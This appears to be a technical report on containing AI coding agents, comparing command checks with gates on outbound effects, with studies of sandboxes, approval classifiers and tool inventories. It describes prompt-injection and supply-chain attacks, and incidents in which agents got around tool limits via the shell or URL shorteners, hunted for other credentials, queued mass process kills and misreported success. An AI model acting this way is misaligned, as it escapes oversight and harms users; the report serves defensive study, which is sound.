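# Reviewing what leaves an AI agent's environment instead of the commands it runs inside

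## An agent's environment and the two places to check it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web service. The model only produces text. A program called the harness extracts the tool calls from that text, runs them and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next call. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session. The agent's environment is everything it can use, including files, running processes, credentials and network connections. The environment is a sandbox if the operating system or a virtual machine enforces its limits; merely telling the model to stay out of a folder does not make it one.

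Someone who wants to keep an agent from doing damage can check it in two places. A command check allows or blocks an action before it runs inside the environment. An effect gate lets the action run but holds anything leaving the environment until a rule, a person or a model releases it. An effect here is the change or disclosure that an action causes. The text of an action may give little indication of its effect, as an ordinary software build shows.

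### One build, checked at the command

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with an example in which a developer asks an agent to fix a Rust project that no longer compiles. Like most software, the project relies on dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that the build tool downloads. One of these packages is malicious. It reads the developer's SSH key, a file that lets whoever holds it log in to the developer's other machines. It also edits the shell configuration, a file of commands that run each time a terminal opens, so any command the package adds will keep running in later sessions. In this report's version of the example, the package also tries to send the key to a server.

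The agent reads the error message, changes a version number in the project's dependency list and issues the tool call `cargo build`. The harness compares that string with its rules and either allows it or prompts the developer. If prompted, the developer sees a two-word command they have typed many times and approves it.

Cargo, Rust's build tool, now compiles the dependencies and runs their build scripts, small programs that a package can include to prepare for its own compilation. The model made no tool call for those scripts, so the harness has nothing else to check. The malicious script reads the key, adds its line to the shell configuration and opens its connection. Cargo prints that the build has finished, the harness passes this on, and the agent reports success. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse, and in one of them an agent stated "No problems occurred"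 right after erasing a file.

It would be unfair to call the developer careless, because deciding well from that prompt would require reading every package's source code. Refusing is no better, since the developer has to run the build to find out whether it works. The developer can only give a single yes or no to the compiling, the key and the connection together.

Attackers already hide malicious code in packages that developers install. In August 2025 they published tampered versions of Nx, a build tool. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a script that ran on installation collected credentials and posted them to a public GitHub repository under the victim's account. It also added a command to shut the machine down to `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`, two common shell configuration files. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the incident's severity as 9.6 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-10894*.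 Microsoft (2026) described a campaign called Miasma, which spread through 32 packages published under a Red Hat name on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Its code ran during `npm install` and took SSH keys, among much else. The attackers had got into the legitimate publishing pipeline, so the packages carried authentic signatures, and a developer who checked them before approving the install would have found them valid.

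### The same build, checked at the edge

If the agent runs the same command, `cargo build`, in a sandbox with gates on files and the network, the developer does not have to approve it.

The script tries to open the SSH key. If the key is not in the sandbox, the attempt simply fails. If it is, the filesystem can stop the read and ask, which is how YoloFS works, the experimental filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built: the developer sees the path, the operation and the name of the process. The edit to the shell configuration goes into staging, a separate place where someone can inspect a change and discard it before it becomes real. To the script the edit appears to have worked, while the real file stays as it was. The connection stops at a network gate, which has to be a separate component because YoloFS covers only files. At the end the developer has something like this to look at:

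- changed: the project's dependency list, one version number
- changed: `~/.bashrc`, one line added
- blocked: build script reading `~/.ssh/id_rsa`
- held: connection from build script to an unfamiliar address

The developer can see, without knowing Rust, that only the version number change is part of fixing a build. The developer keeps that change, discards the other, refuses the connection and looks for a different package.

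Some effects in this run, such as the compiler's temporary files, vanish with the sandbox and never matter to anyone outside it. An outbound effect is one that people, systems or files outside the environment can observe or will keep. Each outbound effect has a commit point, the moment after which nobody can simply discard it. The line in `.bashrc` reaches that point when the developer accepts the staged change and it overwrites the real file. The key reaches it when the first bytes carrying it leave the machine. Despite the similar name, a Git commit (a version recorded in the Git version-control system) made inside a sandboxed copy falls before the commit point, because the developer can still throw it away. A gate has to check an effect before its commit point, because after that it can only record what happened.

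Reading the key fits these definitions awkwardly. A script that reads a secret and does nothing with it has disclosed nothing. Zhong and colleagues gate the read anyway, because it can't be undone and a filesystem can't control where the contents go next. There is a further reason to gate the read when the agent itself opens the file, because the contents come back as a tool result, which goes into the next request to the model. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes that a provider may host that model on its own servers even while the agent edits local files. In that case, the agent's read already discloses the secret to the provider.

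The list above is also easier to review than real attacks are. Miasma sent stolen credentials to a GitHub repository it created in the victim's own account, so a reviewer shown only the destination would have seen an address that developers' machines contact all day. The compiled program is even harder to review. If the developer keeps it, the entry shows that a binary file changed but not what the malicious package put inside it. An effect gate shows what changed during the run, but that may not reveal what a changed file will do when someone runs it elsewhere.

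### The boundary is a choice

"Outside" means nothing until someone has drawn the edge, and the same build produces different outbound effects depending on where the edge lies.

| Edge of the environment | What a gate there can hold | What happens without review |
|---|---|---|
| A scratch directory holding a copy of the project | Files on their way back to the real project; every connection | Edits to throwaway files; the key and the real shell configuration are absent |
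| The developer's laptop | Every connection | The script reads the key and changes the shell configuration |
| The company network | Connections to outside addresses | The same, plus log-ins to internal servers with the stolen key |
| The public internet | Nothing in this example | Everything, including the sending of the key |

If the environment's edge is the laptop, the line in `.bashrc` is not an outbound effect, though the developer would call it damage. A review at the edge protects only what is outside it, so it would not catch that line. If the agent has open internet access, there is hardly an edge left. Someone can still review the finished code before merging it, but by then the key has already left the environment.

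That is a reason to keep the environment small, but a small environment can break programs that read the user's configuration files and package managers that write to shared directories. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites and project builds, after which the harness offered to rerun the command without a sandbox.

The boundary of an agent's environment differs between suppliers, and even between one company's products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three boundaries. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code, the coding agent, works on the developer's own machine, in a sandbox that allows reads, confines writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a virtual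 machine that contains the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside. The malicious build script would find no key in the container, and would find one in the virtual machine only if the user had put it in the shared folder. In Claude Code's sandbox, the script could read the key but could not send it or change the shell configuration.

The boundary around OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a setting, so whether Codex is contained depends on the mode it runs in. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists a read-only mode, a mode that permits edits and routine commands within the workspace, and a full-access mode that removes the limits on files and network.

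One agent can also have several edges. Visual Studio Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but the editor's built-in file tools run outside it, under separate permission checks. The sandbox does not block outbound connections by default, so turning it on would not by itself stop the build script's connection.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem predates language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong outputs are evidence that a program does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson's list of possible leaks ranges from simple ones, such as writing a file into the owner's directory, to strange ones, such as varying the load on the machine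 so that another program can read a signal from the slowdown.

Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would be enough to stop leaks, but Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", since even ordinary operating-system services can carry a signal. The alternative was to let the customer determine what the program puts into its remaining channels, such as the bill for the service, where it could hide a few bits of data. An effect gate works in nearly the same way, with an email or a proposed code change in place of the bill. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The same doubt applies to every gate, since a gate covers only the channels its builder thought of.

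Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005), in *One-way Isolation*, turned part of this into a working Linux system. An untrusted program could read the machine's real files, but its writes went to private copies, and it saw its own version of any file it had changed. At the end, the user saw a summary of the changed files and either committed or discarded the changes. In one test, the researchers planted code in a photo-album program that added a key to `.ssh/authorized_keys`, the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine. The change was easy to spot in the summary, and they aborted the run. Because they knew what they had planted, the test provides little evidence of how often an unsuspecting user would notice.

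Sun and colleagues designed their system to protect integrity but not secrecy. In the build example, it would hold the edit to the shell configuration but let the script read the key. It also restricted network access. For services such as email, they suggested a go-between that accepts messages and delivers them only when the user commits, but they noted that this fails when the program needs a reply.

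In April 2024, Patil, Zhang and colleagues applied similar thinking to language models in *GoEx*. They contrasted "pre-facto validation", in which a person checks proposed code or actions before they run, with "post-facto validation", in which the person judges the outcome. They argued that judging the outcome is often much easier because code is notoriously hard to understand. Since post-facto validation lets actions run first, the team paired it with undo and, for actions that can't be undone, with "damage confinement", which limits the worst case. For example, a user might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but still want to keep the agent away from their bank account.

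The prototype was rough. To undo an action, it could use database transactions or Git, or ask the model to write a reversing call, which was not guaranteed to work. To confine the agent, it searched the user's request for the name of a service and released only the matching credentials. Patil and colleagues also conceded that checking outcomes is not always better. People taste a cake instead of reading the recipe, but for an audit report they might prefer to examine the process. The argument for checking outcomes rests on examples like these, not on trials with reviewers.

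GoEx, now mainly of historical interest, differs from an effect gate because it relies on undo, which often comes after the commit point. GoEx would send a Slack message and delete it if the user objected, but colleagues may have read it by then. An effect gate holds the message for review before it is sent.

### Which effects get which check

Current products combine the two kinds of check. OpenAI says that Codex's sandbox sets the boundary and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Visual Studio Code's documentation distinguishes approval, which controls whether an action may run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which controls which resources a process can reach once it runs. Anthropic uses both because each has gaps. Users tire of prompts, and a model that screens actions will miss some that it should stop.

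The right check depends on the effect. In the build example, compiling needs no check. A fixed rule can keep the SSH key out of reach, because no build needs it. An allowlist, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others, can cover downloads from the package registry. Review of the project edits can wait until the agent has finished.

Checking commands is still useful when a command and its effect are nearly the same thing. A tool call that sends a given text to a given address, or pays a stated sum, contains almost everything a reviewer would want to know. Running it is also the commit point, because restoring the workspace afterwards will not bring back the message or the money. In contrast, the text of `cargo build` reveals almost nothing about what the command will do, and nearly everything the developer wants from it can wait for review.

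## What a check on individual commands can and cannot see

In the build example, the harness had only the string `cargo build` to check. It can compare that string with a list of rules, show it to the user, or pass it to a second model. Claude Code offers all three checks.

### Rules and prompts

A pattern rule compares the text of a command with a template. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that begin with `git push` (Bash is the shell that runs them). The user files each rule under deny, ask or allow. The harness checks the three lists in that order and acts on the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex, spread over 4,700 lines of code, 122 in Visual Studio Code's Copilot, and none in Cursor.

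Matching a command's text is difficult because a shell accepts several commands on one line and lets one program start another. Claude Code splits joined commands and requires permission for each part. But Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the text.

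If no rule decides whether a command may run, the harness can prompt the user. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows the command `npm test` and the agent's description of it, "Run the test suite". The user can refuse, approve once, or approve and not be asked again. The last option saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same repository. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project currently lists as its test, so the saved rule will keep approving the command even if the script changes.

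### A second model as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Auto mode launched in early 2026, and by late November interactive sessions on every plan started in it by default.

Many actions never reach the classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode also suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since commands matching it would skip the classifier.

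The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose, including the descriptions that a person would read in a prompt, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also strips out tool outputs, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't trace where the details in a command came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

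The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a bare yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and can clear the action. Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
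|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

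In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each approval prompt carefully.

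After a block, the session continues, and the agent gets the reason with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, who can resume auto mode by approving the action. An unattended run may have nobody to prompt. At launch, Claude Code terminated such a run when it reached the limit. Under the current rules, it refuses the action and lets the agent continue without a person taking over.

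*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode soon after its launch. The test used 128 prompts for operations work, in four families of tasks. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which resources the agent could touch, how much damage was possible or how risky the step was. The researchers checked 253 state-changing actions against reference answers. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

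Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and see no contradiction. Neither figure gives the miss rate an ordinary user should expect, because one comes from a few dozen incidents at a single company and the other from tasks that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous. Both figures also describe an early version of auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context.

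### What went wrong in 290 reports

Tests like these measure one product on chosen tasks. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of what went wrong for people using 13 different harnesses, though only where files were involved. Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61) appear most often. The reports consist of 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 posts on product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction.

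Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a flaw without demonstrated impact. The researchers read 100 reports to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290. They checked its labels against their own for those 100 and reviewed the rest by hand.

A report can have several causes. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168, and the user's part in approving actions to 105. The model's failures were mostly wrong actions, such as deleting files it had been told to archive. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that redirects the agent.

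In 77 reports, agents used the shell to get around a policy on another tool. A harness can refuse a particular path in its own file-reading tool, but the shell runs third-party programs, many of which can also read files. Another cause, in 52 reports, was a filter that examined shell commands but judged them by their text and so missed their effects.

Badly fitting sandboxes played a part in 41 reports, which count against containment, not command checks. Besides the blocked builds and test suites, some sandboxes cut the agent off from the graphics processor. Repeated offers to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. Even when the sandbox stayed on, it did not protect the files inside it, so agents could still delete project files or leak credentials that the user had shared with the sandbox.

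Eighty reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

These counts don't show how often each failure happens, because users don't report filters that worked or leaks they never noticed. Claude Code may have the most reports simply because many people use it. Still, the study shows that command filters fail in everyday use, and the 52 reports of filters that couldn't detect a command's effects suggest why adding more rules doesn't solve the problem.

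### One effect, many commands

An agent can delete a file with the usual delete command, with a search tool that removes what it finds, or with a line of Python. A denylist, which blocks listed commands and permits the rest, must cover every such method to prevent the deletion. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 denylists from real projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could not fully block the operations they were meant to block.

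An allowlist doesn't have to anticipate every route, but one command it permits can have many effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out the results of an earlier build and builds the program again. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines which files `make clean` deletes. In one workspace it removes only the `build` folder, while in another it removes the source code and the entire Git history. An allowlist that permits the command permits it in both workspaces.

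A rule that restricts effects instead of commands avoids both problems. If the filesystem blocks all writes to the source folder, the deletion fails whichever program attempts it and whatever the Makefile contains.

### Two histories with the same view

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in general terms in *Cordon*. Let H be the history of a task so far, including the user's request, the tool calls, their results and every change they caused. A check M receives only a partial view of H, written π_M(H). If H is harmful, another history H′ is harmless and π_M(H) = π_M(H′), then M can't distinguish them and so can't reliably decide which one to let through.

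M's decision depends only on its view, so it must treat a harmful case and a harmless one the same way if both produce the same view. Blocking stops both the harm and the legitimate task, and allowing lets both through. Randomizing the decision doesn't help. If M blocks that view with probability p, it misses the harmful case with probability 1 − p and wrongly blocks the harmless one with probability p, so the two error rates add up to 1 for any p. A more capable classifier with the same view can't reduce that sum.

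A filter that reads only command text can't distinguish the malicious `cargo build` from a harmless one. The argument doesn't establish how common such indistinguishable pairs are. Most builds are harmless, so a filter that allows them all is nearly always right, but it misses every malicious build with the same command text.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request, command and tool name, but the twin's tool did no damage. TS-Guard, an existing checker, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the twins. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate therefore added up to 1, as they would for random guessing.

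The team's own system, Caper, widens the view. It runs each command in a container with no network access, after saving a snapshot of the container's state. It then gives a model a short report of the files that changed, the secrets that the command read and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise Caper restores the snapshot. In effect, Caper is an effect gate that works one command at a time. The researchers varied what the approving model received:

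| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

More conversation made the model more cautious but no better at telling the twins apart. A prediction from a model that had the command and the files it referred to reduced the harm but didn't keep the harmless twins from being blocked. Only the observed effects reduced both kinds of error. Wu and colleagues designed the pairs so that the text wouldn't help distinguish them, so the size of the gain on ordinary work is unknown. They also didn't test against an attacker who knows about the trial run and makes the tool behave well until it is over.

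The same argument applies to gates on outbound effects. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises the failures and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on call. A filter on outgoing messages can spot the key if it appears word for word, but a summary may reveal confidential material without quoting it. Suppose the draft states that a customer's account was suspended on Monday. The agent may have taken that from a public status page or from a private billing record. The words and the recipient are the same in either case, so a gate that has only those must treat the two cases alike. It lacks lineage, a record of which earlier results each later text draws on. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, keeps such a record.

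A list of effects can also leave out the user's request. A new line in `.bashrc` may be an attacker's work or a shortcut the user asked for. Caper's approver therefore receives the task as well as the report of effects.

Anthropic has since also given its command check information that isn't in the text of the command. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there is any. For a push, the classifier also receives information on whether the destination repository is public or private.

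### What a check before the command can catch

Some harm is done before anything leaves the environment. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode is designed to block that search. Without such a check, the agent could use a token it found to log in to a permitted service, and a network gate would probably allow the login because the token was valid.

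In another test relevant to timing, Wu and colleagues ran 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that are easy to carry out harmfully. Without any check, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 21.2% under YoloFS, which showed the agent its file changes after each command so that it could undo them. The difference is too small to show that YoloFS made things worse, but letting the agent undo its changes had no visible benefit. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that had already been sent out and could not be recalled. Caper, which judged effects before committing them, reduced the rate of harm to 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% for the checkers that relied on text.

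Command checks can also use what the user said. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. A list of effects would show only one deleted job, which matches the request. A classifier with access to the conversation can detect that the user never named this job. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier also blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. The ban can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must hold.

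A check based on the user's intent fails when an attacker deceives the user. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a check based on the user's intent would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the connection.

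Other harm never leaves the environment. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran. If the environment's boundary is the edge of the company's network, none of that damage would have crossed it. Staging protects files, but it can't recover the hours of computation lost when a training job is killed. Discarding the results of a pointless job doesn't recover the computing time it used, either.

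Isolation can also hide an agent from the people who are supposed to be watching it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors running programs for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the monitoring software out, so the whole session looked like a single opaque process from outside, whether Claude was tidying a spreadsheet or running malicious code. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

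## Listing what can leave and whether it can be taken back

The first step in building an effect gate is to list the channels it has to cover. A channel is any route by which an action inside the agent's environment can cause an effect outside it. The list should be based on what the agent's tools, connections and credentials allow, which is often more than its job requires. An agent that only needs to look up orders still has a channel into the order database if its login permits changes.

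Four questions determine how to treat each channel. Can a gate stage the effect? Can anyone reverse the effect once it is real? If not, is there a compensation, meaning a new action that offsets it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge? Who sees the effect first? A colleague who notices a mistake may stop it there, while a program may act on it within seconds.

### The usual channels

Changes to files outside the workspace are among the easiest effects to stage and reverse, because a copy of the old version is enough to restore a file. But a program often reads the changed file before any person does, and restoring a shell configuration file doesn't undo commands that have already run.

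Pushing code to a shared repository can't always be fully undone, even though Git keeps earlier versions. A push can immediately start automated tests or a deployment. If it contains a password, anyone who has copied the repository since then has the password.

Even a network request that only reads a page sends data out. The page's address goes to the site's operator, and an address can contain almost any text. An agent that opens `example.com/search?q=` followed by a customer's phone number has disclosed the number, and the disclosure can't be undone. Other requests look like browsing but change something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, Claude used URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one,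 to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

A message is easy to hold as a draft, but once someone has read it, the sender can only send a correction. The first reader may be another agent. After the exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt, Anthropic employees shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack.

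Many payment services can reserve a sum before collecting it, so a gate can hold the payment at that point. Once the service has collected the money, a refund returns it but not necessarily the fees. Databases can hold a group of changes until someone commits them, and a backup can restore the old values later, although other programs may already have used the new ones. Cloud services vary more in what can be undone. An administrator can shut down a server that an agent started by mistake, but can't recover a deleted disk that had no backup.

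Logs are easy to forget because few people think of them as output. A program that prints its settings when it crashes may write a password to a log, and many companies copy their logs to a service that more people can read. Once someone has seen the password, deleting the log entry doesn't help, and the password has to be changed.

Memory files contain notes that the harness loads into later sessions. They count as outbound because they outlast the session that produced them. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep such records, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned memory from one ordinary session can take effect long after the attacker's session is over. Restoring the file is simple, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of the false note.

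### Five properties instead of one scale

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible is too coarse for classifying channels, and they describe operations by five properties instead. They catalogue eight ways effects can go wrong when an agent repeats a call, abandons a task halfway or works alongside other agents.

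An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but paying an invoice usually isn't. If the connection drops before the payment service confirms the payment, the agent can't tell whether it went through, and a second attempt may pay the invoice twice.

An operation is invertible if another operation can undo it. Moving a meeting to Tuesday is invertible because the meeting can be moved back, but buying a non-refundable flight is not. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent €100 over budget, and it can cancel only the hotel.

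Timing of release covers when an effect becomes visible outside and whether the caller controls that moment. For example, a guest has time to decide if the hotel holds the room until the evening. An employer who sends an offer letter before the hire has final approval no longer has time to decide before the candidate sees the offer.

Determinism means that the same request always has the same effect. A language model asked twice to answer a complaint may write two different replies, so a reviewer who approves the result of a trial run has not approved the result of a second run. The gate should therefore release the exact text that the reviewer read.

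Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Two deposits into a bank account commute, but two saves that each overwrite a shared document don't, because the document ends up as whichever version was saved last. Since commutativity is a property of a pair of operations, a label on one tool can't fully describe it. Whether two operations commute can also depend on circumstances. For example, two withdrawals commute only if the balance covers both.

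Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is safe to retry. Deleting a file may be impossible to reverse, yet an agent unsure whether the deletion worked can safely try again. Adding one to a stock count is easy to reverse, but trying again makes the count wrong if the first attempt worked.

### What the labels on tools reveal

Some of this information could come with the tools. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a harness find and call tools on servers that other organisations run. A server can label each tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world (dealing with outside parties).

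Trofimov and Novikov measured how servers use these labels. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. A single publisher supplied 45.0% of them and filled in all four labels every time, so the overall figures make labelling look more common than it is among other publishers:

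| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label filled in | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four labels filled in | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive label filled in, on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The third row matters because the destructive label doesn't apply to read-only tools. Where the label does apply, servers mark about three quarters of the tools as not destructive. For most of the remaining tools, the label is missing or irrelevant, and a tool without the label isn't necessarily harmless.

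Even a full set of labels omits most of what an inventory needs. No label covers whether a caller can stage an effect, how to compensate for it, who can see it, or how to find out whether an unconfirmed call took effect. The idempotent label marks a tool as safe to repeat but doesn't supply an idempotency key, a unique code that lets a service recognise a repeated request. In November 2025 the protocol gained experimental "tasks", which let a caller check whether a long-running call has finished, but cancelling a task doesn't undo its effects.

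The protocol treats the labels as hints and doesn't enforce them. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so their census doesn't establish how many labels are accurate. It also leaves out servers that run only on the user's machine. Anthropic says a remote tool can change its behaviour after someone has approved it, and suggests trying unfamiliar tools on fake data first. An inventory therefore has to rely on the supplier's documentation and on trials, and someone has to recheck it when a tool changes.

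### Four classes of tool

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, propose a simpler scheme, with a rule for each class:

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs | Finding the date of "next Friday" | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks something up | Listing emails | Don't repeat it unless a write has come in between |
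| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving a calendar event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Sending an email | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

The scheme classifies tools by consequence. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though technically it only adds a message to a mailbox. A separate flag records whether a tool is idempotent, since cancelling an order twice is harmless but adding an item to a cart twice is not. Kovalenko and Redchych cite tests by Li (2026) in which leading agents wrongly repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

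The four classes work well as a first sort for an inventory, but two are too broad. The read class is for tools that change nothing, so it would include a web search even if the search terms disclose a secret. The destructive class groups emails, refunds and deleted events, although a backup may restore the event while the email needs a correction. The scheme also doesn't record determinism or when a release happens.

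### A completed inventory

Suppose a company uses an agent to triage customer-support tickets. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the customer's record, sets a priority, assigns a team and drafts a reply. It can also correct customer records, issue small refunds, message staff, fetch web pages, export files to a shared folder and keep a memory file about recurring problems. Its inventory might look like this:

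| Channel | Can a gate stage it? | Can someone reverse it? | Compensation | Who sees it first? | Safe to repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket priority and team | Yes, as a suggestion | Yes | Rarely needed | Support staff | Yes |
| Reply to customer | Yes, as a draft | No | Correction | Customer | No |
| Message to staff | Yes, as a draft | Only until someone reads it | Correction | Colleagues, or their agents | No |
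| Refund | Yes, as a request | No, once paid | New charge, if the customer agrees | Payment service | Only with an idempotency key |
| Customer record | Yes, as a proposed edit | Yes, with the old value on file | Correct whatever relied on the error | Programs using the database | Yes, if it sets a fixed value |
| Web page request | Yes, before it leaves | No | Replace a leaked key; none for personal data | Site's operator | Usually |
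| File in shared folder | Yes | Only until someone opens it | Corrected version | Colleagues | Yes, if it overwrites |
| Request to the model's provider | Only by removing data first | No | As for web pages | Provider | Usually |
| Log entry | Yes, by filtering | Rarely | As for web pages | Log service | Yes, apart from clutter |
| Memory file | Yes, as a new version | Yes, but not later actions | Recheck tickets handled since | Agent's next session | Yes, if it overwrites |
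| Code repository, cloud settings | No access | – | – | – | – |

The answers depend on how the company set up its systems. For example, if changing a ticket's priority automatically emails the customer, the change needs as much care as a reply. The last row lists channels that shouldn't exist, so that someone can test whether the agent lacks access to them.

### Missing channels and credentials

The most common error is to leave a channel off the list. A file inside the workspace looks contained but becomes a channel if a program outside the sandbox runs it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes sandbox research, published by Pillar Security in July 2026, in which the agent wrote a file and a trusted program later ran it. Settings files can also contain commands. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted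 the folder, so an attacker's command in those settings could run before the question appeared. Anthropic has since changed the order.

An entry can also be too vague. Claude Cowork's allowlist permitted Anthropic's servers because Cowork can't work without contacting them. An attacker's file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination permits every function there, so "Anthropic's servers" should have been at least two rows, one for querying the model and one for uploading files.

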